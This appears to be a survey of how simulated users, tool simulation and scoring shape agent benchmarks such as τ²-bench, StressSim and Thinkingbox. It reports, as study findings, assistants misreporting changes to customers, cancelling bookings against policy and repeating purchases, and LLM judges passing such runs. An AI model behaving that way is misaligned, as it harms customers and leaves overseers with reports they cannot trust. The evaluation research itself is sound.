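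Whether people preferred the revision to the original draft depended on the problem the checker had flagged. They chose the revision in 26 of 34 cases where the draft had ignored what the assistant said, but in only 27 of 47 where the only problem was a reused sentence pattern, which is close to chance. When the problem was length, they preferred the original in 14 of 19 cases. Reused patterns were the most common problem, so many of the fixer's revisions made little difference to readers. A judge's average rating of the simulated user's side of whole dialogues barely changed, from 0.862 to 0.871.

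Invented facts can also get past the checker. In one conversation about the Lakers, the assistant couldn't find the date of the first home game, so the simulated user supplied a date and an opponent that appeared nowhere in the dialogue. Its prompt forbade it to attribute invented facts to the assistant, but not to assert facts of its own. The rest of the conversation built on the invented game. The checker could miss a made-up order number from Nora in the same way. A more direct check would compare each message with the task specification as well as the conversation.

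### Giving the simulated user a phone

A simulated user has less to invent when it can look things up. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) builds its telecom tasks around a mock phone, which is a small database of settings such as airplane mode, SIM card status and roaming. The simulated user has 15 tools that read the phone's state and 15 that change it. The assistant can look up the customer's account but has no access to the phone, so it has to guide the user through the repair.

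In one task, John Smith's phone shows "No Service" because the program has switched on airplane mode and unseated the SIM card. The instruction for the user model playing John mentions neither, so the model can't give away the cause in its opening message. When the assistant asks about airplane mode, the user model checks with a tool and reports that it is on, so it doesn't have to make up what is on the screen. It switches airplane mode off when asked and reports that there is still no signal. The signal returns only after the assistant suggests reinserting the SIM card. The final check looks at the phone's state, so a failed repair can't pass just because the user model says the problem is solved.

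The prompt allows the simulated user to use a tool only when the assistant asks, and to take only one action at a time. The simulated user must also treat anything missing from its instruction as unknown, and wait for questions before giving details.

Barres and colleagues had two reviewers check each of 200 conversations for errors. GPT-4.1 played both the user and the assistant. They called an error critical if it made the task impossible to complete.

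| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Critical errors | 13 (13%) | 6 (12%) | 3 (6%) |
| Harmless errors | 34 (34%) | 14 (28%) | 5 (10%) |
| Broke a rule about turns or dialogue flow | 19 | 11 | 0 |
| Invented or misstated a fact | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Left out part of the instruction | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Stopped too early | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecom to the phone. Invented facts disappeared there, which fits that explanation because the user can read the facts from a tool. The fall in critical errors is weaker evidence, because it depends on three conversations in one domain and six in another. The telecom instructions are also simpler. In the published examples, the retail and airline customers have chains of conditional wishes like Nora's, and omitting one was a common cause of critical errors. The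 team has not yet tried user tools in those two domains, where a customer has much less to operate.

### Deciding when to stop

In all eight telecom errors, the user model ended the conversation too early. The τ²-bench prompt tells the user model to send a stop marker when its goal is satisfied, a transfer marker when the assistant has passed it to a human, and an out-of-scope marker when its instruction doesn't cover the situation. Each time, the model sent the transfer marker before the assistant had made the transfer. The mistake is critical only if the task required that transfer.

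A simulated retail customer made a similar mistake by writing "Please proceed. Thank you!" and attaching the stop marker, so the program ended the conversation before the assistant could change the order. Letting the assistant act once more after any ending marker would probably prevent most of these failures.

A tracker allows a more exact rule. Karthikeyan's customer leaves when

$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{current}} \supseteq \mathcal{T}_{\text{target}}$$

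that is, when the confirmed items include everything on the wanted list. The assistant has to confirm each item first, so a bare "Yes, go ahead" isn't enough to end the conversation. But an order with an unwanted extra dish also meets the condition, and an order for something the kitchen has run out of never does. The "attempted" status in the record used by Mehri and colleagues covers that second case.

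ToolTurns gives the model little control over when a dialogue ends. Each dialogue has exactly three requests, and the program forces the assistant to conclude a request after ten visible messages, though the user can abandon one sooner. Such a limit stops conversations that would otherwise never end, but it also cuts off slow ones. When Mehri and colleagues set a limit of ten exchanges, some simulated users ran out of turns before they had mentioned everything they wanted.

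### A difficult user with an unchanged goal

When a developer wants a simulated user to be difficult, it is harder to tell whether the user is being demanding as intended or malfunctioning. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) presents StressSim, a system that searches for ways to make an assistant fail without changing what the simulated user wants.

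StressSim uses three model calls for each user message. The first updates a record of the goal, which marks each part as not attempted, in progress, completed, failed or a user error. The second, a planner, decides what to reveal or ask, what tone to take and whether to end the conversation. The third writes the message from the planner's decision alone, without the conversation, so it can't reveal a fallback that the planner has held back.

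The search changes only the planner's instructions, separately for each task. A model rewrites the versions that cause the most trouble, using transcripts of how they did, over a budget of 20 conversations. If $\bar S$ is the share of subtasks that the assistant completed and $C$ is 1 for a valid conversation and 0 otherwise, the search tries to maximise

$$R = -\bar S - 5(1-C)$$

Since $\bar S$ can't exceed 1, any invalid conversation scores worse than any valid one, so the planner gains nothing by having Nora refuse to give her postcode or forget the kettle. A conversation is valid only if language-model judges find that the user communicated every required fact, kept pursuing the goal, and was natural, consistent, and neither obstructive nor repetitive. Two human reviewers broadly agreed with the judges' final verdicts (chance-corrected agreement of 0.68 and 0.84). Agreement was lower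 on whether the user had communicated every required fact (0.34 and 0.74), where the judges tended to be too strict.

On 50 retail tasks from τ-bench, the chance that all four runs of a task succeeded fell from 0.320 to 0.100 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 0.296 to 0.112 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Success in a single run fell less steeply, from 0.588 to 0.384 for Gemini and from 0.480 to 0.332 for GPT. All first attempts with the optimised users were valid. A common tactic was to hold back a fallback, an identifier or a later request until a certain point in the conversation.

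These are results for the worst valid customer the search could find, so they don't estimate how an assistant does with ordinary customers. They are also specific to each assistant, so two assistants that were each the target of a separate search have not taken the same test. Planner instructions that had worked against two weaker models had no clear effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, and only a search aimed at it lowered its score.

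### What user errors do to a score

Suppose the simulated user spoils a share $e$ of all dialogues so badly that none of them can succeed, and that the assistant succeeds in a share $p$ of the rest. Out of $N$ dialogues, $(1-e)N$ are sound, so the measured success rate is

$$m = \frac{(1-e)N \cdot p}{N} = (1-e)\,p$$

With $e = 0.1$, a true rate of 0.80 becomes 0.72. The loss is $ep$, so more capable assistants lose more. An assistant with a true rate of 0.40 loses 4 percentage points, and one with a perfect rate loses 10.

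Errors by the simulated user lower the measured score more when a task must succeed in several runs. If such an error independently spoils each run with probability $e$, the measured chance that $k$ runs of a task all succeed is $(1-e)^k$ times the true chance. With $e = 0.1$ and four runs, the factor is 0.66, so a true value of 0.60 would be measured as 0.39. The assistant would look unreliable even though much of the inconsistency came from the simulated user.

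The formula $p = m/(1-e)$ roughly corrects the τ²-bench scores for user errors, where $m$ is the measured score and $e$ is the share of tasks spoiled by the simulated user. GPT-4.1 scored 74% in retail, 56% in airline and 34% in telecom. Dividing by 0.88, 0.87 and 0.94 gives 84%, 64% and 36%, which widens the gap between retail and telecom from 40 points to 48. This assumes that the spoiled tasks were of average difficulty. If simulated users err more often on long, hard tasks, the corrected scores are too high.

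On τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 scored 18 points higher on the telecom tasks when it controlled the phone itself and had no user to guide. Barres and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of communicating. User errors can't explain much of it, because by the same formula, errors that spoil 6% of dialogues would lower a score of 52% by only about 3 points.

An error rate measured with one pair of models may not hold for another. A critical error rate of 6% would cap telecom scores at 94%, but Cho and colleagues list a reported score of 98.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 6% rate comes from three errors in 50 conversations, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 17%. A different assistant may also lead to fewer errors.

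Some user errors raise scores instead. If the assistant succeeds in a share $s$ of the affected dialogues, the formula becomes

$$m = (1-e)\,p + e\,s$$

A simulated user that reveals everything at once can make $s$ larger than $p$. If that happens in 30% of dialogues, with $s = 0.90$ and $p = 0.70$, the measured rate is 0.76. The same user may stop too early in other dialogues, which can offset the increase, so a plausible total score doesn't mean that the errors are rare.

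As long as $e$ is the same for every assistant and $s$ is zero, all scores shrink by the same factor and the ranking survives. If $e$ differs, a better assistant A can fall behind B whenever

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} < \frac{1-e_B}{1-e_A}$$

| | True success rate | Dialogues spoiled by the user | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0.80 | 14% | 0.69 |
| Assistant B | 0.74 | 4% | 0.71 |

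The rates can differ because each assistant gives the user different messages to misread. An assistant that asks for confirmation before every change, as the shop's policy requires, gives Nora an extra chance to say yes and leave too soon. One that breaks the policy by acting without asking avoids that risk.

The spoiled shares in the table come from the experiments with StressSim. With the same ordinary simulated user, Sharma and colleagues judged 86% of first attempts valid when GPT-5.4 nano was the retail assistant, 90% with Kimi K2.6 and 96% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates correspond to seven, five and two invalid conversations out of 50, so the differences could be due to chance, and the order changed on the airline tasks (98%, 92% and 100%). But if the retail rates are right and invalid conversations never succeed, GPT-5.4 nano's success rate in valid conversations could be up to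 12% higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash's, in relative terms, without giving it a higher overall score.

Sharma and colleagues discard invalid conversations and repeat the task, up to 15 times, until they have five valid ones. This removes the factor $1-e$, but it can introduce a bias. Their rule requires the user to have stated or confirmed every necessary fact before the assistant supplies it. An assistant that gives up before asking which lamp Nora wants may leave her no occasion to say. If the judges then marked the conversation as invalid, discarding it would hide the assistant's failure.

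## How tool results are supplied and goal completion is scored

Whether a simulated dialogue counts as a success depends on what the tools returned and on how the scorer compares the outcome with the expected one. The tools can be real functions that read and change a database, or a language model can read each tool call and write a plausible result.

### Executable and invented tool results

An executable database gives consistent results because every call works on the same rows. After the exchange tool changes order 1002, the next lookup of that order includes the change. The drawback is that the database takes a lot of work to build. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) cites AppWorld, a simulated world of apps for testing agents, which took about 100,000 lines of code and 1,800 unit tests over 14 months.

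A language model can simulate tool results from a description of each tool, but nothing ensures that its results are consistent. Suppose Nora's assistant asks which lamps are in stock and the model returns "white and brass". Nora chooses white, but when the assistant calls the exchange tool, the model returns "white unavailable" because it has no stock table to consult. Nora's instruction doesn't cover this, so the simulated user improvises and takes brass. The expected outcome is a white lamp, so the assistant fails although it made no mistake. A careless assistant may also pass if the model reports success for a return that the shop's code would have rejected.

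### What each check misses

A final-state check compares the database after the dialogue with the one the expected actions would produce. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks that uses this check. It compares hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data, and then lists any fields that differ. The check also catches changes that nobody requested.

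A final-state check doesn't cover what the assistant wrote or how it reached the final state. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in 477 of the Thinkingbox tasks, an assistant can pass even if it makes the right change and then misreports it to the customer. If the assistant exchanges Nora's lamp before she confirms, the database ends up the same as if the assistant had waited. When the correct response is to refuse a request, an assistant that does nothing also passes.

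Evaluators therefore add other checks, each of which can go wrong in its own way:

| Check | What it examines | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Final-state check | The database | The assistant refunds Nora's card but tells her she will get store credit, and passes |
| Required-information check | Whether the assistant's messages contain listed facts | The assistant swaps Mei Davis's two dollar amounts, and passes if the program only searches for the figures |
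| Action check | Whether the expected tool calls occurred | The assistant completes a purchase twice, and passes because the expected call is there |
| LLM judge | The transcript | The assistant politely cancels a booking that the policy says it must not cancel, and passes |

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) is a Salesforce benchmark of 555 customer-management tasks. Each task lists the checks that apply to it, and the assistant has to pass all of them. In the published example, an assistant ran a $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply, its tool calls and their order all passed, but it failed the state check because the loyalty balance was 310 instead of 155. For four systems examined in the paper, scoring only the replies would have raised the success rate by 10.5 to 11 percentage points.

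A benchmark that combines checks can still score assistants wrongly. In CRM-Agent-Bench, 529 tasks list expected actions but only 200 check any part of the database, so a duplicate purchase could go undetected in tasks without a database check. An action check can also fail an assistant that reached the goal with different actions. Action mismatches were the most common type of failure for all 16 systems, and some of them may have been harmless.

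The benchmark limits its LLM judge to questions about the assistant's replies. The judge must quote the words that support each decision, and a program confirms that the quotation exists. The judge can't overrule the other checks. This division of work is sensible because many failed dialogues look fine. Of 79,853 failed Thinkingbox runs, 80.9% ended cleanly after at least one call to a tool that changes data.

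### Forbidden changes that judges passed

A company with live customers has no expected database to compare the outcome with, so it often gives the transcript to an LLM judge. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (November 2026), Im tested how well such a judge can replace the benchmark's own scoring, called native scoring. The test used 2,160 dialogues on 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini as the assistants. Im gave each transcript to a GPT-4.1-mini judge twice, with the tool calls and the customer's instruction but without the policy or the answer key.

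The judge gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of dialogues but agreed with native scoring in only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 dialogues that native scoring failed and failed 17 of the 1,153 that native scoring passed, for an overall pass rate of about 96%. A judge that passed every dialogue would have agreed with native scoring 53.4% of the time, so reading the transcripts added less than three points. The high self-agreement is also less impressive given this pass rate, since a judge that passes almost every dialogue will usually repeat its verdict.

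To find out which verdicts were right, two people labelled 120 of the dialogues without seeing any scores. They confirmed 11 in which the assistant changed data when it should have changed nothing. In one, the assistant cancelled a flight reservation at the customer's request, although the policy didn't allow it to. The judge passed the dialogue because the customer got what they wanted and the conversation ended politely.

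Im repeated the test with stronger judges, with and without the policy document. For comparison, the table includes native scoring and a rule that checks only whether a change occurred when the task called for one. The judges in the table read complete transcripts.

| Evaluator | Agreement with people on whether the task was done correctly | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct dialogues failed (of 55) |
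|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Change/no-change rule | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

The policy document barely affected the two weaker judges. It led GPT-5.6 Sol to catch every forbidden change, but also to mark as failures 40 of the 55 dialogues that people considered correct. A developer could therefore get a lenient or a harsh result from the same model by changing its prompt.

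The simple rule has a perfect record on forbidden changes because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the answer key expected none, which is what the rule checks. The rule's agreement with people is better evidence, and on that measure GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy did not differ significantly from the rule. The rule also can't detect a wrong change, such as sending Nora a brass lamp, when some change was due.

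The human labels also have limits. The two annotators, Im and a colleague, agreed fairly well on whether the task was done correctly, but poorly on whether the assistant had followed the policy (chance-corrected agreement of 0.31). On policy compliance, none of the evaluators beat a rule that always answers "compliant". The final-state check can also miss policy violations. Im cites a study of the airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues, in which 8 to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the final database was correct.

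A model that checks an assistant also needs the right evidence. In some of Im's runs, a second model had to approve each change in advance but received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail dialogue, the order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, so the checking model couldn't confirm it and rejected a legitimate change five times. The dialogue ended without the change.

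### Inferring the final state

In February 2026, Chuang and colleagues at PayPal described proxy-state evaluation, which is meant to check the final state without requiring a real database. A language model infers what the database would contain. The method starts from a scenario that lists the user's goal and facts, the system's initial facts, the expected final state and the expected behaviour of the assistant.

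Let $s_0$ be the system's initial facts, $q_k$ the assistant's $k$-th tool request and $\tau_{\le k}$ everything that has happened up to and including its result. One model, $f_{\text{tool}}$, writes the tool result $r_k$, and another, $f_{\text{state}}$, writes the new inferred state $\tilde s_k$:

$$r_k = f_{\text{tool}}(s_0, \tilde s_{k-1}, q_k), \qquad \tilde s_k = f_{\text{state}}(\tau_{\le k})$$

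In Nora's case, $s_0$ would list the white and brass lamps. When the exchange tool reports success, the state model records the exchange on order 1002, and the next tool result must be consistent with that record. The state model infers the state from the whole history at each step instead of updating its previous answer, so that one mistake doesn't carry forward. At the end, a judge compares the inferred state and the assistant's messages with the scenario.

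This makes invented results much more consistent but doesn't guarantee that they are correct. Tool results contained unsupported information in 1.33% of dialogues with the default GPT-5 setup, and in 3.61% when the weaker GPT-4o tracked the state. People checked 50 of the states inferred partway through dialogues and judged 92% correct. The method also relies on the tool model to determine whether a change succeeded, so if the model wrongly reports success, the change is still recorded in the state.

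Chuang and colleagues report more than 90% agreement between their judges and people, but for goal completion, two experts and the judge all gave the same answer in only 82.7% of cases. The figure was 94.7% for both invented tool results and invented user statements, and the three figures average 90.7%. Agreement between the judge and either expert alone may be higher than 82.7%, since a three-way match is harder to reach.

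The judge also attributes each failure to the user or the assistant. It found the user at fault in 3.55% of dialogues with a "power user" who gives all the requirements at the start, 5.14% with a confused user and 5.50% with an ambiguous one. The main results use the power user to keep user errors low, which also makes the test easier because the assistant rarely has to ask for anything.

Language models play every part except the assistant under test, so the choice of those models could determine the ranking. Chuang and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, and then with Gemini in all the supporting roles. The table shows the share of goals completed in 51 test scenarios, each run ten times.

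| Assistant | GPT-5 in all supporting roles | GPT-5 simulates, Gemini judges | Gemini in all supporting roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 85.8% | 75.8% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, further trained | 77.3% | 71.9% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% | 65.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.7% | 62.2% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.6% | 53.8% | 64.6% |

The order of the five assistants stayed the same, and Gemini did not favour itself. But scores moved by up to 12 points, and the gap between the further trained Qwen model and Gemini grew from about 1 point to 9. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern when two judges scored the same 2,070 runs. Their completion scores correlated at 0.89, but averaged 0.18 for one judge and 0.35 for the other. A developer can use either judge to compare two clearly different assistants, but a score above 75% doesn't establish that an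 assistant is ready.

### Success once and success every time

One run per task doesn't show whether an assistant would succeed again. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes three measures: pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt; pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds; and pass^k, the chance that all $k$ succeed. Pass@k suits tasks such as writing code, where someone can check several attempts and keep the best. Pass^k is more relevant for a shop assistant, because each of Nora's requests changes a real order and she won't make the same request four times to get one success.

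Suppose an assistant succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task. To estimate both measures, consider every way to choose $k$ of those runs:

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If an assistant succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. The estimate of pass@4 is 1, because only two runs failed and any set of four must include a success. Some evaluators estimate pass^k by raising the observed success rate to the power $k$, which here gives $0.75^4$, or about 0.32. That estimate is too high on average.

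τ-bench introduced pass^k in 2024. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single retail runs at the time but had only a 25% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Thinkingbox offers more recent evidence, with 20 runs of each of its 507 tasks:

| Assistant | Average success in one run | Tasks with at least one success | Tasks with 20 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
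| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% |

GPT-5.4 beat GPT-6 Astra by seven points on a single run, but Astra completed almost twice as many tasks in all 20 runs. Astra also failed 147 tasks in all 20 runs, compared with 45 for GPT-5.4, so its results are more consistent. If every task had the same 66.5% chance of success, Claude Opus 5 would succeed in all 20 runs on about one task in 3,500. It did so on nearly half, so most of the variation is between tasks it reliably completes and tasks it reliably fails.

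This affects how to spend a testing budget. If $\theta$ is the true success rate on a task, $M$ the number of tasks and $N$ the number of runs per task, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\operatorname{Var}(\theta)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]}{N}\right)$$

More tasks reduce both terms, while more runs reduce only the second. Extra runs are still necessary to measure consistency. *VitaBench* (2025), a benchmark of interactive tasks, used 32 trials to choose its number of runs and settled on four.

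### How much of the variation comes from the user

A low pass^k may reflect an inconsistent assistant, a simulated user whose wording changes between runs, or both. Li and colleagues say that their 20 runs differ in both the user's wording and the assistant's behaviour, and they don't separate the two.

Their data nevertheless suggest that the simulated user can't account for most of it, at least with the strongest assistants. The opening message in Thinkingbox is fixed, and the simulated user writes only the later ones. In an audit of 15,000 conversations, 39% contained no later user message. For Claude Opus 5, the simulated user wrote 527 messages across 1,000 conversations, so at least 473 of those conversations had none. The audit excluded tasks on which the simulated user wrote nothing with any of the 15 assistants, so the share of conversations without a later user message could be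 higher over the whole benchmark.

Assistants also vary considerably before the user has any influence. In *WatchPoint* (2026), which tests web development, the simulated user responds only after a first attempt fails. When the same model made two sets of first attempts, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one set and failed in the other, even though the researchers had set the model's temperature, which controls random word choice, to zero. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) likewise found that scores from single runs differed by 2.2 to 6 points, and traced variation at temperature zero to the software that runs the models and to the test environments.

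An average score can hide changes in the outcomes of individual tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 of CRM-Agent-Bench's 555 tasks in each of two rounds, but 30 tasks had different outcomes. The simulated user ran at temperature zero, but its messages could still differ between rounds if the assistant's replies did.

Changing the model that plays the user gives only indirect evidence of how much the simulated user affects scores. In *AppWorld-UL*, this produced standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.4 points on two success measures for an agent based on GPT-5.5. Ordinary repeats can vary by about that much, so the user models may have made little difference. The judge also adds variation. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had a judge score the same dialogues three times, and the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 points for two models. Three complete reruns gave 1.21 and 0.70, but these samples are too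 small to estimate the simulated user's share of the variation by subtracting the judge's.

A direct test would pause a dialogue just before one of Nora's messages, generate ten versions of that message and let the assistant continue ten times from each. If success rates differed between the versions by more than chance would explain, the user's wording would be responsible. If the rates were similar but below 100%, the inconsistency would come from the assistant.

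### Scoring on another assistant's conversation

Stored dialogues remove variation in the user's behavior, but they also change what the test measures, because the assistant under test has to supply the next step in a conversation that another assistant began.

Suppose the stored assistant looked up Nora's lamp, found that black was sold out and offered white or brass. Nora chose white, and the assistant under test now has to call the exchange tool. It may do this perfectly even if it would have promised her a black lamp without checking if it had handled the earlier turns, because the stored history already includes the check. Conversely, if the stored assistant forgot to ask for Nora's postcode, the assistant under test may ask for it and fail because the stored next step is something else.

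Let $c_A(h)$ be the chance that assistant $A$ takes a correct next step after history $h$. A test on histories written by assistant $B$ measures the left-hand quantity, while $A$'s behaviour with customers depends on the right-hand one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim B}\,[c_A(h)] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{h\sim A}\,[c_A(h)]$$

The two can differ in either direction, and collecting more dialogues from $B$ doesn't bring them closer.

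The stored test also restarts from a good history after every error. An assistant that gets 95% of steps right would score 95%, but if a dialogue has ten steps and any error makes it fail, the assistant would complete only about 60% of dialogues. CRM-Agent-Bench avoids this by testing assistants in live conversations. Stored dialogues are still useful for narrower checks, such as whether an assistant fills in the exchange tool's arguments correctly once Nora has chosen white.

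## How simulated users differ from people given the same tasks

A scorer can check that Nora gets a white lamp, but not whether a person in her place would have written the same messages. To test this, researchers can give people the same instructions and the same assistant, then score the conversations in the same way. Two studies from 2026 did this with tasks from τ-bench. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* covers the whole benchmark and compares people with 31 models. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used far fewer tasks but recruited people in four countries.

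| | *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 451, all in the United States | About 40 in each of eight groups and 22 in a ninth, from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria |
| Tasks | All 165 (retail and airline) | 18 retail tasks |
| Conversations with people | 495, three per task | Four per participant |
| Assistant | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Assistant's success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (US participants) |

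In both studies, participants read a task instruction next to a chat window, played the customer and decided when to stop. Seshadri and colleagues removed names and personality cues from the instructions and asked participants to write as they normally would, without inventing facts. In the larger study, participants also filled in a survey about the assistant, and a GPT-5 judge discarded conversations with poor role-play or careless answers. One of the researchers checked 51 of the judge's decisions and found that it had rejected 6 of 40 good conversations and accepted 2 of 11 bad ones. The filter favours people who stick closely to their instructions, so it probably makes the human conversations look more like the simulated ones.

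### Politeness, brevity and disclosure

Real people playing Nora would probably be ruder than the model and write less. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* gives these shares of the user's messages:

| The message | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Has three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contains "please", "thanks", "sorry" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty ("maybe", "I think") | 7.3% | 14.6% |
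| Changes the request ("instead", "on second thought") | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Seshadri and colleagues also used GPT-4o as the user and found a similar difference in politeness. 39.2% of its messages contained a polite phrase, compared with 19.9% of people's. It also asked questions about twice as often (18.8% against 9.8%). But its messages averaged 13.4 words, within the range of 11.2 to 14.8 for the groups of participants. The model's messages may therefore be about the right length on average but not include the very short ones that people sometimes send.

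The evidence that simulated users give away too much is weaker. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini wrote 43% of its words in its first two messages, and people wrote 32%. This measure counts words, not facts, and it is automatically higher when a conversation is short. In one published pair of conversations about returning an air purifier, GPT-4o finished in three turns and the person took eight. Both gave a name and postcode only when the assistant asked for them. The person typed just "Daiki Johnson 80273", the assistant failed to find the account, and the conversation continued. The pair illustrates the simulated user's brevity but does not clearly show it giving away too much.

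*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* reports that people were more accusatory in response to mistakes than any of the simulated users, which tended to change their requests instead of complaining. But the counts come from word patterns in all of the user's messages, whether or not the assistant had just made a mistake, so they don't only measure reactions to mistakes. If Nora answered the news about the lamps with "White instead, then", that would count as a change of strategy, even though she is only following her instructions.

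### The User-Sim Index

To compare many simulated users at once, the study combines six scores into a User-Sim Index. Four of them cover behaviour: communication style ($D_1$), how the user gives information ($D_2$), clarification ($D_3$) and reaction to errors ($D_4$). Each is an average over several measures like those above. If a measure has the value $M$ for the simulated user and $H$ for people, its score is

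$$100\cdot\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

The score is 100 when the two values are equal. GPT-4o scores about 48 out of 100 for politeness, calculated as $2\times15.3/(49.0+15.3)$, and about 7 for its share of very short messages.

The fifth part uses the calibration error, which is the average gap, across task difficulty levels, between the assistant's success with simulated users and with people. If $s_i^{\text{sim}}$ and $s_i^{\text{people}}$ are the two success rates at level $i$, and $w_i$ is that level's share of the tasks or conversations, then

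$$\text{CE}=\sum_i w_i\,\bigl|s_i^{\text{people}}-s_i^{\text{sim}}\bigr|$$

The gaps can't cancel, because the formula ignores their direction. The last part, $E$, measures how closely the model's answers to the survey match people's. The index is the plain average:

$$\text{USI}=\tfrac{1}{6}\bigl(D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100(1-\text{CE})+E\bigr)$$

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the simulated users, at 76.0. The three groups of human participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another, so even the best simulated user differed from people much more than people differed among themselves. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Four models that their developers had trained specifically to imitate people scored between 47 and 67.

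The index is only a rough measure of realism because it weights rare behaviours as heavily as common ones. On the 50-task subset, people asked a clarifying question in 0.8% of their messages. A simulated user that never asks one scores 0 for this behaviour, while one that asks in 1.0% of messages scores 89.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether the behavioural part of the index can detect deliberately flawed simulated users. They made some approve broken work, some stop early and some state all their requirements at the start. They then compared groups of 100 conversations. Groups made up entirely of flawed conversations scored lower than normal groups only 55% to 61% of the time, depending on the flaw, compared with 50% for guessing. The simulated users were asking for apps, documents and designs, not refunds, and the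 team was proposing a rival measure. Still, the index did little better with early disclosure (61%), which it is supposed to capture, than with the other flaws.

### An attempt to fix the behaviour by prompting

Developers can prompt a simulated user to be less polite and less forthcoming. The study behind the index tested this with GPT-5-mini on the 50-task subset, using a new prompt that told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back and show frustration after errors.

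| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that change the request | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
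| Calibration error | | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The prompt moved politeness and early disclosure toward the human figures. Uncertainty, which had been about right, rose too high, and asking for frustration reduced emotion. Part of the fall in the index comes from its sensitivity to rare behaviours, since a drop from 1.3% to 0.7% in emotional messages lowers that measure by about 30 points. The calibration error is also uncertain with so few tasks. But the prompt clearly didn't make the simulated customer more human overall, although a developer who checked only politeness would have thought it did.

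### Too easy, and too hard on the hardest tasks

The assistant did better with most of the general-purpose models as simulated users than it did with people. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* calls this an "easy mode". Seshadri and colleagues found what looks like the opposite on their hardest tasks, where simulated users never succeeded but US participants succeeded 30.8% of the time. On tasks where simulated users succeeded 60% of the time, people succeeded 39.0% of the time. The calibration error over all six difficulty levels was 15.1 percentage points.

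The two results are compatible. With three tasks at each level from 0% to 100%, the simulated success rate is 50.0% by design. The overall rate with people is 45.2%, so the simulated users are also slightly too easy on average. A developer who looked only at the totals would see a gap of about 5 points and miss larger errors in both directions, including gaps of 31 and 21 points at individual levels.

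Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may be an artefact of how the tasks were chosen. Seshadri and colleagues ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both user and assistant, sorted the tasks by number of successes, and used the same five runs to score the simulated users. A task with a true success rate of 0.3 fails all five runs with probability $0.7^5$, or about 17%, and would then be scored at 0% for simulated users. A person or the same model trying it again would probably do better than that. Success rates would fall on a second try for tasks that succeeded all five times partly by luck.

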